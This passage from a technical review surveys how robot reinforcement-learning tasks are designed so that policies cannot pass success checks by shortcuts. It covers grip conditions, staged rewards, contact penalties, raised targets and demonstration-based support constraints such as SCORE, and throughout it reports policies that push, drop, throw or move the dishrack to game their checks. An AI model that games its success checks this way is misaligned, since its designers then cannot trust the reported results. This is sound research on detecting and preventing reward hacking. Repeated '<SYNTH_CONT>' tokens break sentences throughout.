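The most direct remedy is to make the grip part of the success check. Foong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HANDFUL*, did this for a simulated arm with a four-fingered LEAP Hand. The hand first lifts a small block. It then does a second job with its free fingers while still holding the block: pushing another block, pressing a button, twisting a knob, pulling a drawer or picking up a second block. Lifting the first block counts as a success if:

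- the block is within 0.03 m of its goal
- the block is off the table
- every finger assigned to the grasp is within 0.07 m of the block's centre

The last two conditions define "grasped" and also apply during the second job. They are included because a hand might open the drawer but drop the block.

In 75 trials on a physical robot, 15 for each job, the robot completed the second job 61 times but still held the first block at the end of only 34 of those trials. If success had depended on the second object alone, without the extra conditions, the success rate would have been 81% instead of 45%. The 27 drops were probably accidents rather than a learned trick, since the arm was replaying movements from successful simulated episodes.

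Under this definition, a block is "grasped" when the fingers are close enough to it, even if they don't grip it. The blocks are about 3 cm wide, so a fingertip can be 5 cm from the nearest face and still be close enough. A block lying on an upturned palm between open fingers would count as grasped.

Pavlichenko and Behnke (2023), in *Dexterous Pre-grasp Manipulation for Human-like Functional Categorical Grasping*, trained a simulated hand to grasp drills, spray bottles and mugs as a person would to use them. In one version of the task, the index fingertip had to come within 1 cm of a given point, such as the drill's trigger, with the hand at the right angle. They foresaw that a hand could meet both conditions with its other fingers wide open, so they also required it to raise the object 15 cm above the table. This requirement tests the grip by its effect, so raising the object any other way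 would also satisfy it.

A task that ends with the robot letting go of an object cannot require the robot to be gripping it at the end. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) handles this by splitting household chores into short subtasks for a simulated Fetch robot. "Pick" succeeds only if the robot is gripping the object. "Place" starts with the object in the gripper and succeeds only if the robot has let go of it and the object is within 15 cm of the goal.

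Logged events such as grasps and drops show how the robots succeeded. In the tidying chore, robots trained by reinforcement learning set the object down within 15 cm of the goal in 26.8% of "Place" episodes. In another 25.3%, they let go farther away and the object dropped into the goal area. Both count as success, although a dropped cup might break. In 3.6% of episodes, they got the object to the goal but never let go.

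A log like this could also catch the push in "move can pot", the RoboTwin task from *SimpleVLA-RL*, if the check required the robot to hold the can until it reached the pot. If the check only required a grasp at some point before then, the robot could grip the can for an instant and then push it, much as the simulated hand in Irpan's story picked up the hammer and threw it.

### Rewarding the grasp in stages

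A stricter success check makes success rarer, and an untrained robot may never achieve it by chance. Designers therefore often add rewards for the steps that lead up to it. PickCube, a basic task in the simulator ManiSkill, is a compact example. A robot arm has to bring a cube to a target that may be above the table. In the current version, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the reward at each step is

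reach + grasped + grasped × place + placed × still

"Reach" rises towards 1 as the gripper approaches the cube, and "place" rises towards 1 as the cube approaches its target. "Still" rises towards 1 as the arm slows down. "Grasped" and "placed" are each 1 or 0. On success, the code replaces the whole sum with 5.

Multiplying "place" by "grasped" means that the robot earns nothing for pushing the cube closer to the target. But success requires only that the cube is within 2.5 cm of the target and the arm is nearly still, so a push can still earn the success reward of 5 per step if the target is low enough. A push that gets the cube there in 12 of the 50 steps, as in the earlier example, earns at least 38 × 5 = 190. A grasp that closes on the cube at step 10 and delivers it at step 25 earns at most 10 × 1 + 15 × 3 + 25 × 5 = 180. The grasp terms guide the learning, but pushing still earns more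 for low targets.

A bonus for gripping can also teach a robot to grip the object and go no further. Unlike a potential-based hint, this bonus is added at every step and never subtracted later. In PickCube, the robot earns about 2.24 per step for holding the cube motionless 20 cm from its target. Success earns 5, so the robot gets more reward by moving the cube to the target, provided the episode continues afterward. If success ended the episode, the robot would get more reward from three more steps of holding than from finishing.

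Pavlichenko and Behnke sized their rewards so that completing the task is worth more than holding the object indefinitely. Success earns 5,000 and ends the episode, while holding the object earns at most 25 per step. With their discount factor of 0.95, holding it forever is worth at most 25 / (1 − 0.95) = 500, a tenth of the reward for success. They report that changing which rewards were larger often hindered learning, because the policy collected the easy reward for holding and did not explore the harder step of turning the object.

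They also guarded against the robot repeatedly raising and lowering the object. A reward for every centimetre gained, with no penalty for a centimetre lost, would encourage this, as with the bicycle that circled its starting point. Their lift reward instead depends on the object's current height and stops rising at 15 cm.

### Why Meta-World changed its rewards

The rewards in Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a single arm, were redesigned for a different reason. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original designers first wrote a reward for picking up an object and carrying it over a wall. It led the gripper through a fixed sequence: move above the object, descend, close, rise, travel and descend again. For the other tasks, the designers removed the steps that each task did not need. On some tasks, a policy that optimized the resulting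 reward never reached a high success rate. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) says the developers rewrote many of the rewards after users reported problems with them. Neither paper mentions a shortcut as the reason.

The second version has mostly separate rewards for the 50 tasks. The designers wanted a standard algorithm to be able to learn each task within 20 million steps. They also wanted rewards of similar size that did not dictate particular movements, such as rising to clear a wall. Each condition, such as whether the gripper holds the object, gets a value between 0 and 1, and the designers combine two conditions a and b with the Hamacher product:

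ab / (a + b − ab)

The combined value is never larger than the smaller of the two values. If an object is exactly at its goal (b = 1) but hardly held (a = 0.1), the combined value is 0.1, whereas adding the two would give 1.1 out of a possible 2. When "held" and "at the goal" are combined this way, the robot gains little reward from pushing the object to the goal without holding it.

The new rewards also had to depend only on the current state, whereas the original one depended on whether the gripper had closed earlier. This restriction makes learning simpler, but it limits which shortcuts the reward can rule out. Such a reward can encourage the robot to hold an object while moving it, but once the robot has let go, the reward is the same whether it carried the object or pushed it to the same place.

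According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* documentation, users can still choose either version. McLean and colleagues trained several algorithms with both and found higher success rates with the second. PaCo's success rate on a set of ten tasks, for example, rose from 26.2% to 73.6%. They attribute the improvement mainly to the more uniform size of the rewards, but they did not measure how the robots moved the objects.

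### Penalizing contact and speed

Rewards for a grasp do not stop the robot from doing other things as well, such as pressing on the table or using a finger it will need later. HANDFUL's reward for the first lift therefore combines four positive terms with three penalties:

| Term | Weight | Value at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Palm near the block | 2.0 | 1 − tanh(5 × distance in metres) |
| Grasping contacts close to the block | 2.5 | Share of these contacts within 0.05 m |
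| Block near its goal | 40.0 | 1 − tanh(5 × distance) |
| Grasping contacts very close to the block | 7.5 | Average of exp(−20 × distance) |
| Idle fingers touching the block | 1.0 | Minus their total force, down to −1.5 |
| Speed of the joints | 1.5 | Minus the length of the velocity vector |
| Hand touching the table | 1.0 | Minus 0.05 × force, down to −1 |

"Contacts" here means the tips of the grasping fingers and the palm. The term for the block's position has by far the largest weight. A perfect grip earns at most about 21.5 per step before penalties while the block is still on the table 20 cm from its goal, compared with 52 at the goal, so the reward favors lifting the block.

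The pushing reward doesn't depend on the grip, unlike the corresponding term in PickCube. Only the success check requires the grip, so the reward and the check can conflict. The robot receives up to 20 per step for bringing the second block to its goal from 40 cm away. If it drops the first block, it loses at most 7.5 per step for the lost grip and receives a penalty of a little over 4 per step while the block lies on the table. If the robot could push the second block only by dropping the first, it would therefore gain about 8 per step, even though the episode would fail the success check. The remedy is either the larger penalty derived from the equal-return argument or a pushing reward that the robot receives only while it holds the first block.

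The penalty for pressing on the block with the idle fingers stops growing at a total of 1.5 newtons, and the penalty for pressing on the table stops growing at 20 newtons. These caps keep a chance collision from overwhelming the rest of the reward, but they give a robot that already has to touch the table little reason not to lean on it. For the pushing task, Foong and colleagues replaced the capped table penalty with a fixed penalty of 4 for any contact plus an amount that keeps growing with the force.

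Some penalties apply to contact between specific parts. A button press, for example, counts only if the hand does not touch the guard around the button. In the knob task, the penalty also covers contact between the held block and the knob. Its purpose is to keep the knob from knocking the block out of the hand, but it should also discourage the robot from using the block as a tool. If the penalty covered only the fingers, a robot could avoid it by pushing with whatever it was holding.

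*ManiSkill-HAB* uses a hard limit instead of a penalty. A "Pick" episode fails if the robot's collision forces, added up over all steps, exceed 5,000 newtons. Because only the total counts, a single blow of 4,900 newtons is allowed, even though a steady 25 newtons would reach the limit over a 200-step episode. A second limit on the force in any one step, as in *SafeVLA-Bench*, would rule out such a blow. Strict limits also reduce the success rate. When Shukla and colleagues lowered the total to 1,400 newtons, which they base on industrial safety standards, performance on picking and placing dropped by 5 to 20%.

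HANDFUL's speed penalty adds up each joint's speed over all steps, so the total is proportional to the distance the joint travels, however quickly it moves. At 20 steps per second, a joint that turns by 1 radian in one second has a speed of 1 for 20 steps, while a joint that does so in half a second has a speed of 2 for 10 steps. Both add up to 20, so apart from discounting, a quick punch is penalized no more than a slow push along the same path. Squaring the speed would penalize the faster movement more, with totals of 20 and 40. Even then, the arm in the experiment by Vargas and colleagues might have kept punching the box, since it pressed on the box and let the release throw it. Any speed penalty can also lead the robot to keep still early in training, when it rarely earns the larger rewards.

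### Requiring the robot and the object to be at rest

An object can pass through its target without staying there, so many success checks also require something to be at rest. PickCube requires the arm's joint speeds to be below 0.2 but doesn't limit the cube's speed. A cube that the arm tosses up to a target stays within 2.5 cm of its highest point for about 0.14 seconds, or two to three steps at ManiSkill's usual 20 steps per second. An arm that threw the cube and stopped in time could in principle pass the check. Limiting the cube's speed as well would make this much harder. HANDFUL, for example, requires its drawer to be open with the handle at rest.

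The timing of the success check also matters. *ManiSkill-HAB* mainly reports whether an episode succeeded at any moment. In the tidying chore, 65.8% of "Place" episodes met this standard, but only 55.7% were still successful at the end, mostly because the robot then exceeded its force limit. HANDFUL runs each episode for its full length and checks success at the final step. This avoids counting a block that only passes through its goal as a success, but it ignores everything that happened earlier.

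A reward for stillness can teach a robot to do nothing. PickCube avoids this by giving the reward only when the cube is at its target.

### Fixing the table in place

None of these conditions would have stopped the arm that moved its table in Chopra's report, because the table can come to rest with the block on it and the arm never has to touch the block. The simplest remedy for both this case and the toppled table in Irpan's story is to fix the table to the floor, so that the block's distance from its target can change only if the block moves across the tabletop.

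Designers do fix objects in other tasks. The project page *task definition* describes a robot hand that turns a key in a fixed lock. During training, the software shifts the starting position of any fixed object by up to 1 cm in each horizontal direction and rotates it by up to 0.1 radians, which stops a policy from relying on one exact position.

A policy trained with an immovable table can learn to lean on it. The arm can brace itself or press a block down with any force and the table never moves, but a light table in a real kitchen would slide. Where the real furniture can move, a designer could leave the simulated table free and subtract a penalty such as k × |Δt|, where Δt is the table's movement in one step and k sets the size of the penalty. Penalizing each step's movement is safer than penalizing only the difference between the table's starting and final positions, because the robot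 could then shove the table and pull it back without penalty. If the penalty covers only the table, the robot can still use the same shortcut with a tray or a mat under the block.

The argument for anchoring the table is geometric, since a fixed table cannot carry a block. A movement penalty has not been tested in training for the reported table cases, so its effectiveness there is unknown.

### Putting the target in mid-air

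A designer can also rule out pushing without mentioning the grip in the reward, by placing the target above the table. An arm cannot slide a block across the table to a point 20 cm above the surface. This is probably the most dependable of these remedies against pushing, because it changes what the robot can achieve rather than how much reward each method receives.

Raising the target rules out pushing only if the target is high enough. PickCube draws the target's height at random between 0 and 30 cm above the cube's starting height and accepts an error of 2.5 cm. As long as the cube lies flat, a push can reach at most 2.5 / 30, or about 8%, of the targets. The share is larger in FetchPickAndPlace because its designers deliberately place some targets on the table.

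A high target still leaves the robot other ways to raise the block. It could scoop the block onto its closed fingers, or force the fingers open against the block like the disabled gripper in the evolutionary experiment. It could also throw the block, but would gain little under FetchPickAndPlace's reward. A block thrown so that it peaks at the target stays within 5 cm of it for about 0.2 seconds, so the robot avoids the −1 penalty on only five of the 50 steps. The Farama Foundation describes the task as keeping the block at the target indefinitely, and computing the reward at every step fits that goal better than counting a single success at any moment.

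High targets also make the task harder to learn, so Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of their episodes with the block already in the gripper. Plappert and colleagues found this unnecessary when some of the targets were on the table, but they give no comparison or explanation.

Learning to push may have helped the arm learn to grasp. An arm that has learned to push spends much of each episode with its gripper beside the block. If it opens and closes its fingers at random there, it will sometimes catch the block, and hindsight replay can turn even a small accidental lift into a success for a target at that height. When all the targets are in the air, the arm has less incentive to stay near the block. It still learns about pushing from hindsight replay of its failed episodes, but no episode requires it to use that skill.

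A simpler explanation is that easy targets of any kind provide early rewards and make training more stable. To distinguish between the two explanations, a researcher could keep the table targets but place each one across a gap too wide to push the object over, so the arm would have to grasp for these too. If grasping then became much harder to learn, pushing was probably the useful step.

Mixing targets on the table with targets in the air still rewards pushing when the target is on the table. A designer who wants the robot to grasp every time could start with both kinds and later remove the targets on the table, or add a grip condition once the robot can lift.

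### Few experiments count the shortcut

The best way to test any of these remedies is to train the same robot with and without it and count the episodes in which the robot pushes, throws or drops the object. None of the studies of reward terms for grasping discussed here did this. They usually removed part of the reward and reported the success rate or learning speed.

In Pavlichenko and Behnke's experiment, which is typical, a policy given a fully specified target grasp reached a success rate of 97% in training. Without any of the rewards for reaching, holding and turning the object, it reached only about 50%. Removing one of the three slowed learning, and the reward for holding mattered most. In the version that required lifting, removing a single term made little difference, which they attribute to lifting itself forcing the hand to learn to hold. These results show that the terms help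 a robot learn, but not that they prevent a shortcut. The first stage of training in that version did not require lifting. The researchers could have counted how often the hand met its target with open fingers during that stage, but they don't report this.

Foong and colleagues removed the division between grasping and idle fingers and trained each job with five random seeds:

| Second job | With the division | Without it |
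|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| Press a button | 77.8% | 44.3% |
| Twist a knob | 61.5% | 49.4% |
| Pull a drawer | 78.9% | 59.0% |
| Pick up a second block | 76.5% | 0.0% |

The division mattered most where the hand needed free fingers, which suggests that it made the second job possible rather than discouraging a shortcut. In another comparison, Foong and colleagues trained one policy on both stages, with a reward that changed partway through the episode. This policy failed completely on three of the five jobs. They observed that such policies often pursued the second job without learning a stable grasp, which resembles a shortcut, but they did not count how often this happened.

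*ManiSkill-HAB* counts how often its robots succeeded in each way, but only for one reward design. Its nearest equivalent to a controlled comparison varied the demonstrations used to train imitation-learning policies. Policies trained only on careful placements placed the object about three times as often as they dropped it, while those trained only on drops dropped it more than twice as often as they placed it. The same event log would also work for comparing reward terms. A researcher could train policies on PickCube using only low targets, with and without a grip requirement in the success check, and count the successes in which the gripper never closed on the cube.

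## Restricting the policy to demonstrated behaviour

A grip condition or a contact penalty blocks only the shortcuts that its designer foresaw. A designer can instead keep the reward unchanged, show the robot how to do the task and limit training to behaviour similar to the demonstrations. Whether this stops a robot from pushing depends on what the demonstrations contain and how strictly training limits the robot to them.

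### Robot hands with and without demonstrations

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints on four tasks: moving a ball to a target, turning a pen, opening a latched door and driving in a nail with a hammer. They used 25 demonstrations per task. A person wearing a sensor glove in virtual reality recorded the demonstrations for every task except the pen, for which an already trained policy supplied them. They first trained the new policy to imitate the demonstrations, then improved it with reinforcement learning, adding a term to each update that favoured the demonstrated actions.

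Imitation alone usually failed. In the hammer task, the hand often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Adding reinforcement learning with a sparse reward raised success to 90% after the equivalent of about 6 hours of robot time. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning never solved the task with the sparse reward and needed 50 hours with a hand-designed one.

The policies trained without demonstrations also moved strangely, holding the hammer in unnatural grips, and performed badly when the researchers changed the ball's size or mass. The policies trained with demonstrations moved more like a person and performed better under these changes. However, only the policies without demonstrations used the hand-designed rewards, which may have caused some of the odd movements. The researchers also judged the movements by eye.

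*From One Hand to Multiple Hands* (2022) describes a clearer case of an indirect shortcut. A robot hand had to open a door, and an episode succeeded once the hinge had turned more than 60 degrees. A policy trained with demonstrations, using the method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, grasped the handle. A policy trained without them pressed hard on the handle and dragged the door open by friction. Both counted as successes because the check depended only on the hinge. The evidence is pictures of the two policies at work, which don't show how consistently training with demonstrations produces the grasp.

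The method also works on physical hands. In *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), 20 demonstrations per task, collected by guiding the robot's fingers, roughly halved the training time.

But the demonstrations do not constrain the policy for long. Rajeswaran and colleagues multiplied the weight of the extra term by 0.95 after every round of training, so that the policy could eventually do better than its demonstrator. By round 55, when the hammer policy reached 90% success, the weight had fallen to about 6% of its starting value. With further training, the policy could have drifted towards any behaviour that earned more reward. The model in *SimpleVLA-RL*, which was trained without a penalty for moving away from its initial policy, drifted from the grasps in its demonstrations to pushing.

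### Two kinds of lasting constraint

A distance constraint keeps the policy statistically close to a base policy that imitates the demonstrations. A support constraint lets the policy choose freely among the actions that the base policy could produce, however rarely it produces them, and excludes all others. In symbols, training maximizes the simulated return J_sim(π) subject to one of these conditions:

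- distance: D(π, π_base) < ε
- support: supp(π) ⊆ supp(π_base)

Here D measures how much two policies differ, ε is the largest difference allowed, and supp(π) is the set of actions that π gives a nonzero probability in a given situation.

*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an arm that has to reach a lightbulb. A real barrier blocks the direct path, but the simulator omits it. The base policy learned from real demonstrations, so it goes around the barrier, but it is slow and sometimes misses the bulb. Unconstrained training in the simulator produces a policy that moves straight towards the bulb and would hit the real barrier. A distance constraint keeps the arm near its old paths, which corrects some misses but preserves the slow detours and can add new collisions. A support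 constraint lets the arm take the fastest demonstrated route every time and correct a miss by using actions from another demonstrated route.

Some invented numbers show why a distance constraint can go wrong. Suppose the base policy takes a long route 90% of the time and a shorter one 10% of the time, and never goes straight. A common way to keep a policy close is to add a loss for failing to imitate the demonstrations. This corresponds to the measure

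D = Σ p_base · ln(p_base / p_new)

where the sum runs over the routes. The same formula with the two policies swapped is another common choice.

| New policy | Imitation measure | Swapped measure | Within the support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the short route 99% of the time and the long one 1% | 3.82 | 2.22 | Yes |
| Goes straight 10% of the time and otherwise acts like the base policy | 0.11 | Infinite | No |

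The imitation measure penalizes the improvement heavily but hardly penalizes the collisions. Swapping the two policies in the measure rules out the collisions, but a tight limit would still force the arm to take the long route much of the time.

Support constraints come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) found that distance constraints can work badly when the recorded behaviour varies more in some situations than in others, because they don't adjust their strength to the situation. For example, people may reach for a cup in many ways but close their fingers on it in only one, so a single limit may be too tight for the reach or too loose for the grip. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) similarly found that when the best policy differed greatly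 from the reference policy, a penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking also stopped genuine improvement.

### Steering a frozen policy

Yu and colleagues' method, SCORE, enforces the support constraint through the base policy's random input. The base policy is a flow-matching network that turns a random vector z and an observation o into an action a = π_base(o, z). With the same observation, different values of z might lead the hand to approach a cube from the left or from the right. Normally the software draws z at random. SCORE freezes the base policy and uses reinforcement learning to train a small second network, the steering policy, to choose z. This can make some of the base policy's actions more common.

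Yu and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm with a LEAP Hand. They recorded 90 to 170 demonstrations for each of eight tasks by remote control and trained a separate base policy on each set. They scanned the real scenes to build simulated copies, in which 4,096 robots could train at once. The robot earned 10 points for success, judged by the same check as in the evaluation, and received small penalties for moving its joints fast and for abrupt actions. The dishrack task had a larger success reward and a small additional reward for returning the arm to its starting position. The reward did not specify how to hold or move an object.

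The full method relaxes the constraint slightly by adding a small correction a_r to each action:

a = π_base(o, z) + a_r

The correction allows the precision that tasks with a multi-fingered hand often need. It also lets the robot depart from the demonstrated actions, so it is safe only if nearby actions also work on the real robot. Both networks ran on the physical robot without further training.

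### Results on eight physical tasks

The full method raised the average success rate on the physical robot from 37.8% to 89.9%, and the robot finished in 36.8% fewer steps. Yu and colleagues compared it with four other ways of training in simulation:

| Method | Constraint | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Imitation only | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | None | 61.8% | 17.8% |
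| RialTo | Distance, through an imitation loss | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual-RL | Distance, through small corrections | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Steering alone | Support | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE | Support, with small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The simulated tests varied the scenes more widely than the real ones, which explains why some policies did better on the real robot.

Each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, so the success rates for individual tasks are rough estimates. Over all 121 trials, SCORE succeeded 110 times and Residual-RL, the best baseline, 78 times, a gap too large to be due to chance.

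Unconstrained training made the robot less reliable. In a task that involved pushing a soft ball into a goal, FPO learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only in the simulator. FPO scored 91.1% in simulation but 20.0% on the real robot, while SCORE scored 50.4% in simulation and 60.0% on the real robot. In the lightbulb task, FPO twisted so forcefully that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table.

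A robot trained with RialTo learned a shortcut much like the moved table in Chopra's report, despite the method's distance constraint. It was supposed to put a plate into a dishrack, but in simulation it learned to move the rack until the success check passed, without putting the plate in it. Its success rate was 67.5% in simulation, but it failed all 20 real trials. Yu and colleagues show and describe these behaviours but do not count how often each one occurred.

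The results depended heavily on the strength of the distance constraint. In the cube-picking task, RialTo learned a dangerous strategy far from the demonstrations when the imitation loss had a weight of 100, and kept the base policy's mistakes when the weight was 100,000. The best compromise was 10,000, which gave 60% success on the real robot, compared with 30% for the base policy and 100% for SCORE. The researchers also tried adding an imitation loss to FPO, but no weight they tested gave a better balance between improvement and transfer.

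Not all of these comparisons isolate the constraint. RialTo, for example, first trains a policy that uses the simulator's exact object positions, then trains another to copy it from camera data. Residual-RL is a fairer comparison because it is SCORE without the steering. It succeeded 59.5% of the time using corrections alone, compared with 79.2% for steering alone and 89.9% for both together. This is good evidence that steering helped and that a strict support constraint was too tight for some tasks. Adding corrections to steering raised success on the dishrack task from 65% to 90%, for instance, but made no difference on the lightbulb or ball tasks.

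Yu and colleagues also prove that the best policy in simulation under a support constraint is the best such policy on the real robot. The proof assumes that reweighting the actions of a policy that works in reality never produces one that fails, and that the simulator ranks workable policies correctly. Their results give some reason to doubt the second assumption, since steering alone and the full method almost tied in simulation but differed by more than 10 points on the robot.

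Even if both assumptions hold, the proof concerns only what a real robot can do, not what the designer wanted. A push that works on a real table meets the proof's conditions, just as a grasp does.

### What the demonstrations have to contain

Steering can only bring out behaviour that the base policy already produces at least occasionally. Yu and colleagues showed this with two sets of 110 demonstrations of picking up a cube. Both contained the same 70 good demonstrations. One added 40 good grasps, and the other added 40 demonstrations in which the operator deliberately missed, dropped or knocked the cube and then tried again. The base policies performed about equally well, but steering reached 100% success with the retries and only 40% without them. Demonstrations that look worse can be more useful because they contain recoveries.

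Failed attempts also helped. In another test, 40 demonstrations covered only the right side of the workspace. Success after steering rose from 30% to 64% when the researchers added 10 recordings of the hand moving towards a cube on the left without grasping it.

The constraint also excludes good methods that are missing from the data. The researchers tried to steer two base policies to pick up a carrot. One had learned to grasp bottles and sometimes pinched them by the neck. It succeeded 67% of the time when steered for the carrot, but only 22% when steered just for bottles. The other had learned to grasp cups and never pinched anything. Steering it failed because picking up a carrot requires a precise pinch, which no choice of z could produce.

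A constraint that kept the policy strictly to the demonstrated behaviour would also have ruled out the push in *SimpleVLA-RL*. That would be a loss for a designer who only wanted the can to end up beside the pot.

### Contacts from a single demonstration

In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) restrict a different part of the behaviour. Their method encourages the robot to touch the same parts of the objects in the same order as in one real demonstration, but lets it find its own movements. They point out that some contacts transfer to a real robot much better than others. Unlike SCORE, ConCent changes the reward.

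They tested it on a toy shape sorter, in which a gripper has to put a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole. The method has three steps:

1. The software represents the objects as clusters of small spheres. It replays the recorded robot actions in simulation and adjusts the spheres until the block moves more as it did in the camera recording.
2. It replays the demonstration with the adjusted spheres and records which parts touch. The gripper touches the block, the block touches the box around the hole, and then the block touches the hole's inner wall.
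3. Reinforcement learning rewards the robot for reproducing each of these contacts in turn.

In a simplified form, the reward for a contact stage is

r = exp(−d_max / σ)

where d_max is the largest remaining distance between any two parts that should touch, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Using the largest distance means that the robot can't earn full reward by making one contact and neglecting the rest. Pushing the block with the back of the gripper would earn little during the picking stage, because the inner faces of the fingers would be too far from where they should be. Further terms penalize unnecessary pushing or turning of the objects, and an episode ends early if two bodies overlap too deeply.

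After training a vision-language-action model on the resulting simulated episodes, Kim and colleagues ran 20 real trials of each version:

| Adjusted contact shapes | Reward for demonstrated contacts | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 16 of 20 |
| Yes | No | 10 of 20 |
| No | Yes | 4 of 20 |
| No | No | 6 of 20 |

The versions without the contact reward used a hand-designed reward for aligning and lowering the block.

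The contact reward appears to help only if the simulated contacts are fairly accurate. With the original shapes, it did no better than the hand-designed reward, presumably because it led the robot to reproduce the wrong contacts. With the adjusted shapes, it beat the hand-designed reward 16 to 10, but a rough significance test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The evidence for a gap between the full method and the version with neither component is much stronger.

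The adjustment reduced the average error in the block's simulated position from 13.1 to 9.1 mm, still far more than the 1 mm of clearance on each side of a centred block. The test covered only the last stage of one task. All four versions used the same ConCent policy to pick up and align the block, so the experiment does not show whether the contact reward stops the robot from pushing the block instead of grasping it. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the method on soft objects, longer assemblies or hands with several fingers.

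### Pushes that a constraint lets through

A constraint based on demonstrations cannot exclude a push that the demonstrations contain. In SCORE's ball task the push was intended, and the operators had shown the robot how to push the ball into the goal. The limitation becomes a problem when a general-purpose robot learns from a mixture of tasks. Yu and colleagues trained one base policy on cubes, bottles and credit cards. The card demonstrations included sliding contact, and after steering the robot sometimes used a similar slide to recover a cube. With cubes placed over a wider area than in the cube demonstrations, the combined policy succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 55% for a policy trained on cubes alone. The sliding was useful here, but a designer who wanted to prevent it for cubes could not have relied on the support constraint.

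If the data contain both acceptable and unacceptable methods, the policy needs another criterion for choosing between them. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built 32 simulated household tasks that a robot can complete either by a harmful shortcut or without causing damage. Their software gives every object a health score of 100 and lowers it when, for example, the load on the object exceeds a set threshold. They report that reinforcement learning with this signal reduced damage. Such a signal could make a robot use the gentler of two demonstrated methods, but it would not penalize a push that causes no damage.

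The support of the base policy can also be wider than the demonstrations. SCORE limits the robot to what the base network can produce, and an imperfect network may produce movements that no operator made. By the mathematical definition, the support of a base policy with normally distributed actions excludes nothing, because a normal distribution gives every number some chance of occurring. Yu and colleagues use such a policy in one of their proofs. In practice, the protection depends on the network turning ordinary values of z into sensible actions, and on the steering policy not finding extreme values that lead to strange ones.

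It is doubtful that a support constraint would have stopped the push in *SimpleVLA-RL*, because the model gives every possible action token some probability, so its support in the strict sense already included pushing. A cutoff that excluded very unlikely actions might have blocked the first pushes, or it might have allowed them if each small movement was common enough in a grasp. Nobody has trained the model with such a cutoff and counted the pushes.

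In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) also steer a frozen policy through its random input, but they can train the steering inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next. They warn that steering can exploit errors in these predictions, so when they train in the world model they add an imitation loss that keeps the steered actions close to those the frozen policy would produce from ordinary random input. Over a sequence of eight simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 63.7% to 74.8%. The imitation loss reduces the risk that the robot exploits a rare action, but it also brings back some of the pull towards the base policy's habits that SCORE was designed to avoid.

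## Pushing, tilting and using walls on purpose

While some researchers penalize robots for pushing, others train them to push, tilt and brace objects, usually because the robot can't grasp the object as it lies. A large box lying flat on a table is too wide for most grippers to hold from above, and the table keeps the fingers from reaching around its sides. The robot may still pick it up by using a wall or the edge of the table.

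### Extrinsic dexterity

Chavan Dafle, Rodriguez and colleagues (2014) named this kind of skill in *Extrinsic Dexterity*. The term means manipulating an object with resources outside the hand: gravity, contact with nearby surfaces, or fast arm movements. The paper covers objects already in the hand. For example, a person might press two chopsticks against a tabletop to even them up, or tilt a hand so that something rolls from the fingertips to the palm. Later papers also use the term for objects the robot has not yet grasped.

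The 2014 paper quotes Lynch and Mason, two earlier researchers who hoped robots would use "a richer set of manipulation primitives, including pushing, throwing, and striking". In Irpan's story, a simulated hand dismayed its designers by striking a nail and later throwing a hammer at it.

Chavan Dafle and colleagues used a hand whose three fingers share a single motor, so on its own it can do little more than open and close. They scripted 12 ways of changing its grip and ran each 50 times on an industrial arm. Ten worked every time, although one of these was a plain squeeze that needs no outside help. Tossing a prism so that it flipped in the air worked 41 times, and rolling it out of the fingers onto the ground worked 34 times.

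These trials were fairly easy to pass. A person usually placed the object before each one, and success required only the right type of grip, not an exact position. When the researchers ran a long sequence of moves without stopping, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, mostly because one move left the prism too far off centre for the next. Still, the robot followed a script on real hardware, so its success did not come from a loophole in a reward or an error in a simulator.

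### Tilting a box against a support

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses*, used reinforcement learning for the flat-box problem. An arm with a ball-shaped tip pushes the box against a fixed support and then pivots one side upwards, so that a second arm can get its gripper underneath. The reward at each step is

r = λ₁θ − λ₂d

where θ is the tilt of the box, d is the distance between the ball and the box, and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive weights.

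The tilt term is an object-state reward, and it keeps growing after the box has tilted far enough for a gripper. Sun and colleagues ended any training episode in which the tilt passed 45 degrees, to keep the box from turning over and over. This also ends the reward, so the robot does better to hold the box below that angle. They also say they regularly checked each reward term "to prevent reward exploitation", but they don't describe the checks or any exploit they found. The remark shows that designers who want indirect manipulation worry about shortcuts too, but it doesn't help much in judging the remedy.

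The policy was trained in simulation with one size of box and a vertical wall. On a physical arm, it tilted all seven test objects far enough. The easiest needed to reach 18 degrees and reached 48, while the one with the smallest margin needed 15 and reached 18. The arm could also use a sponge, a sheet of cardboard or the second robot's fingertips as the support. These results are peak angles rather than success rates over repeated trials, so they don't show how reliable the policy was.

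### Using a wall without a reward for it

Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, trained a single arm with an ordinary two-fingered gripper to turn a box and grasp it. The software gives the arm a target grasp that is on the side of the box and partly below the tabletop. The arm typically pushes the box against the wall of a bin with its upper finger, rotates it, lets it drop onto the lower finger and settles into the grasp.

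The reward contains no term for touching the wall or turning the box. It penalizes two things:

- the distance and angle between the gripper and the target grasp
- the depth below the tabletop of six points on the target grasp

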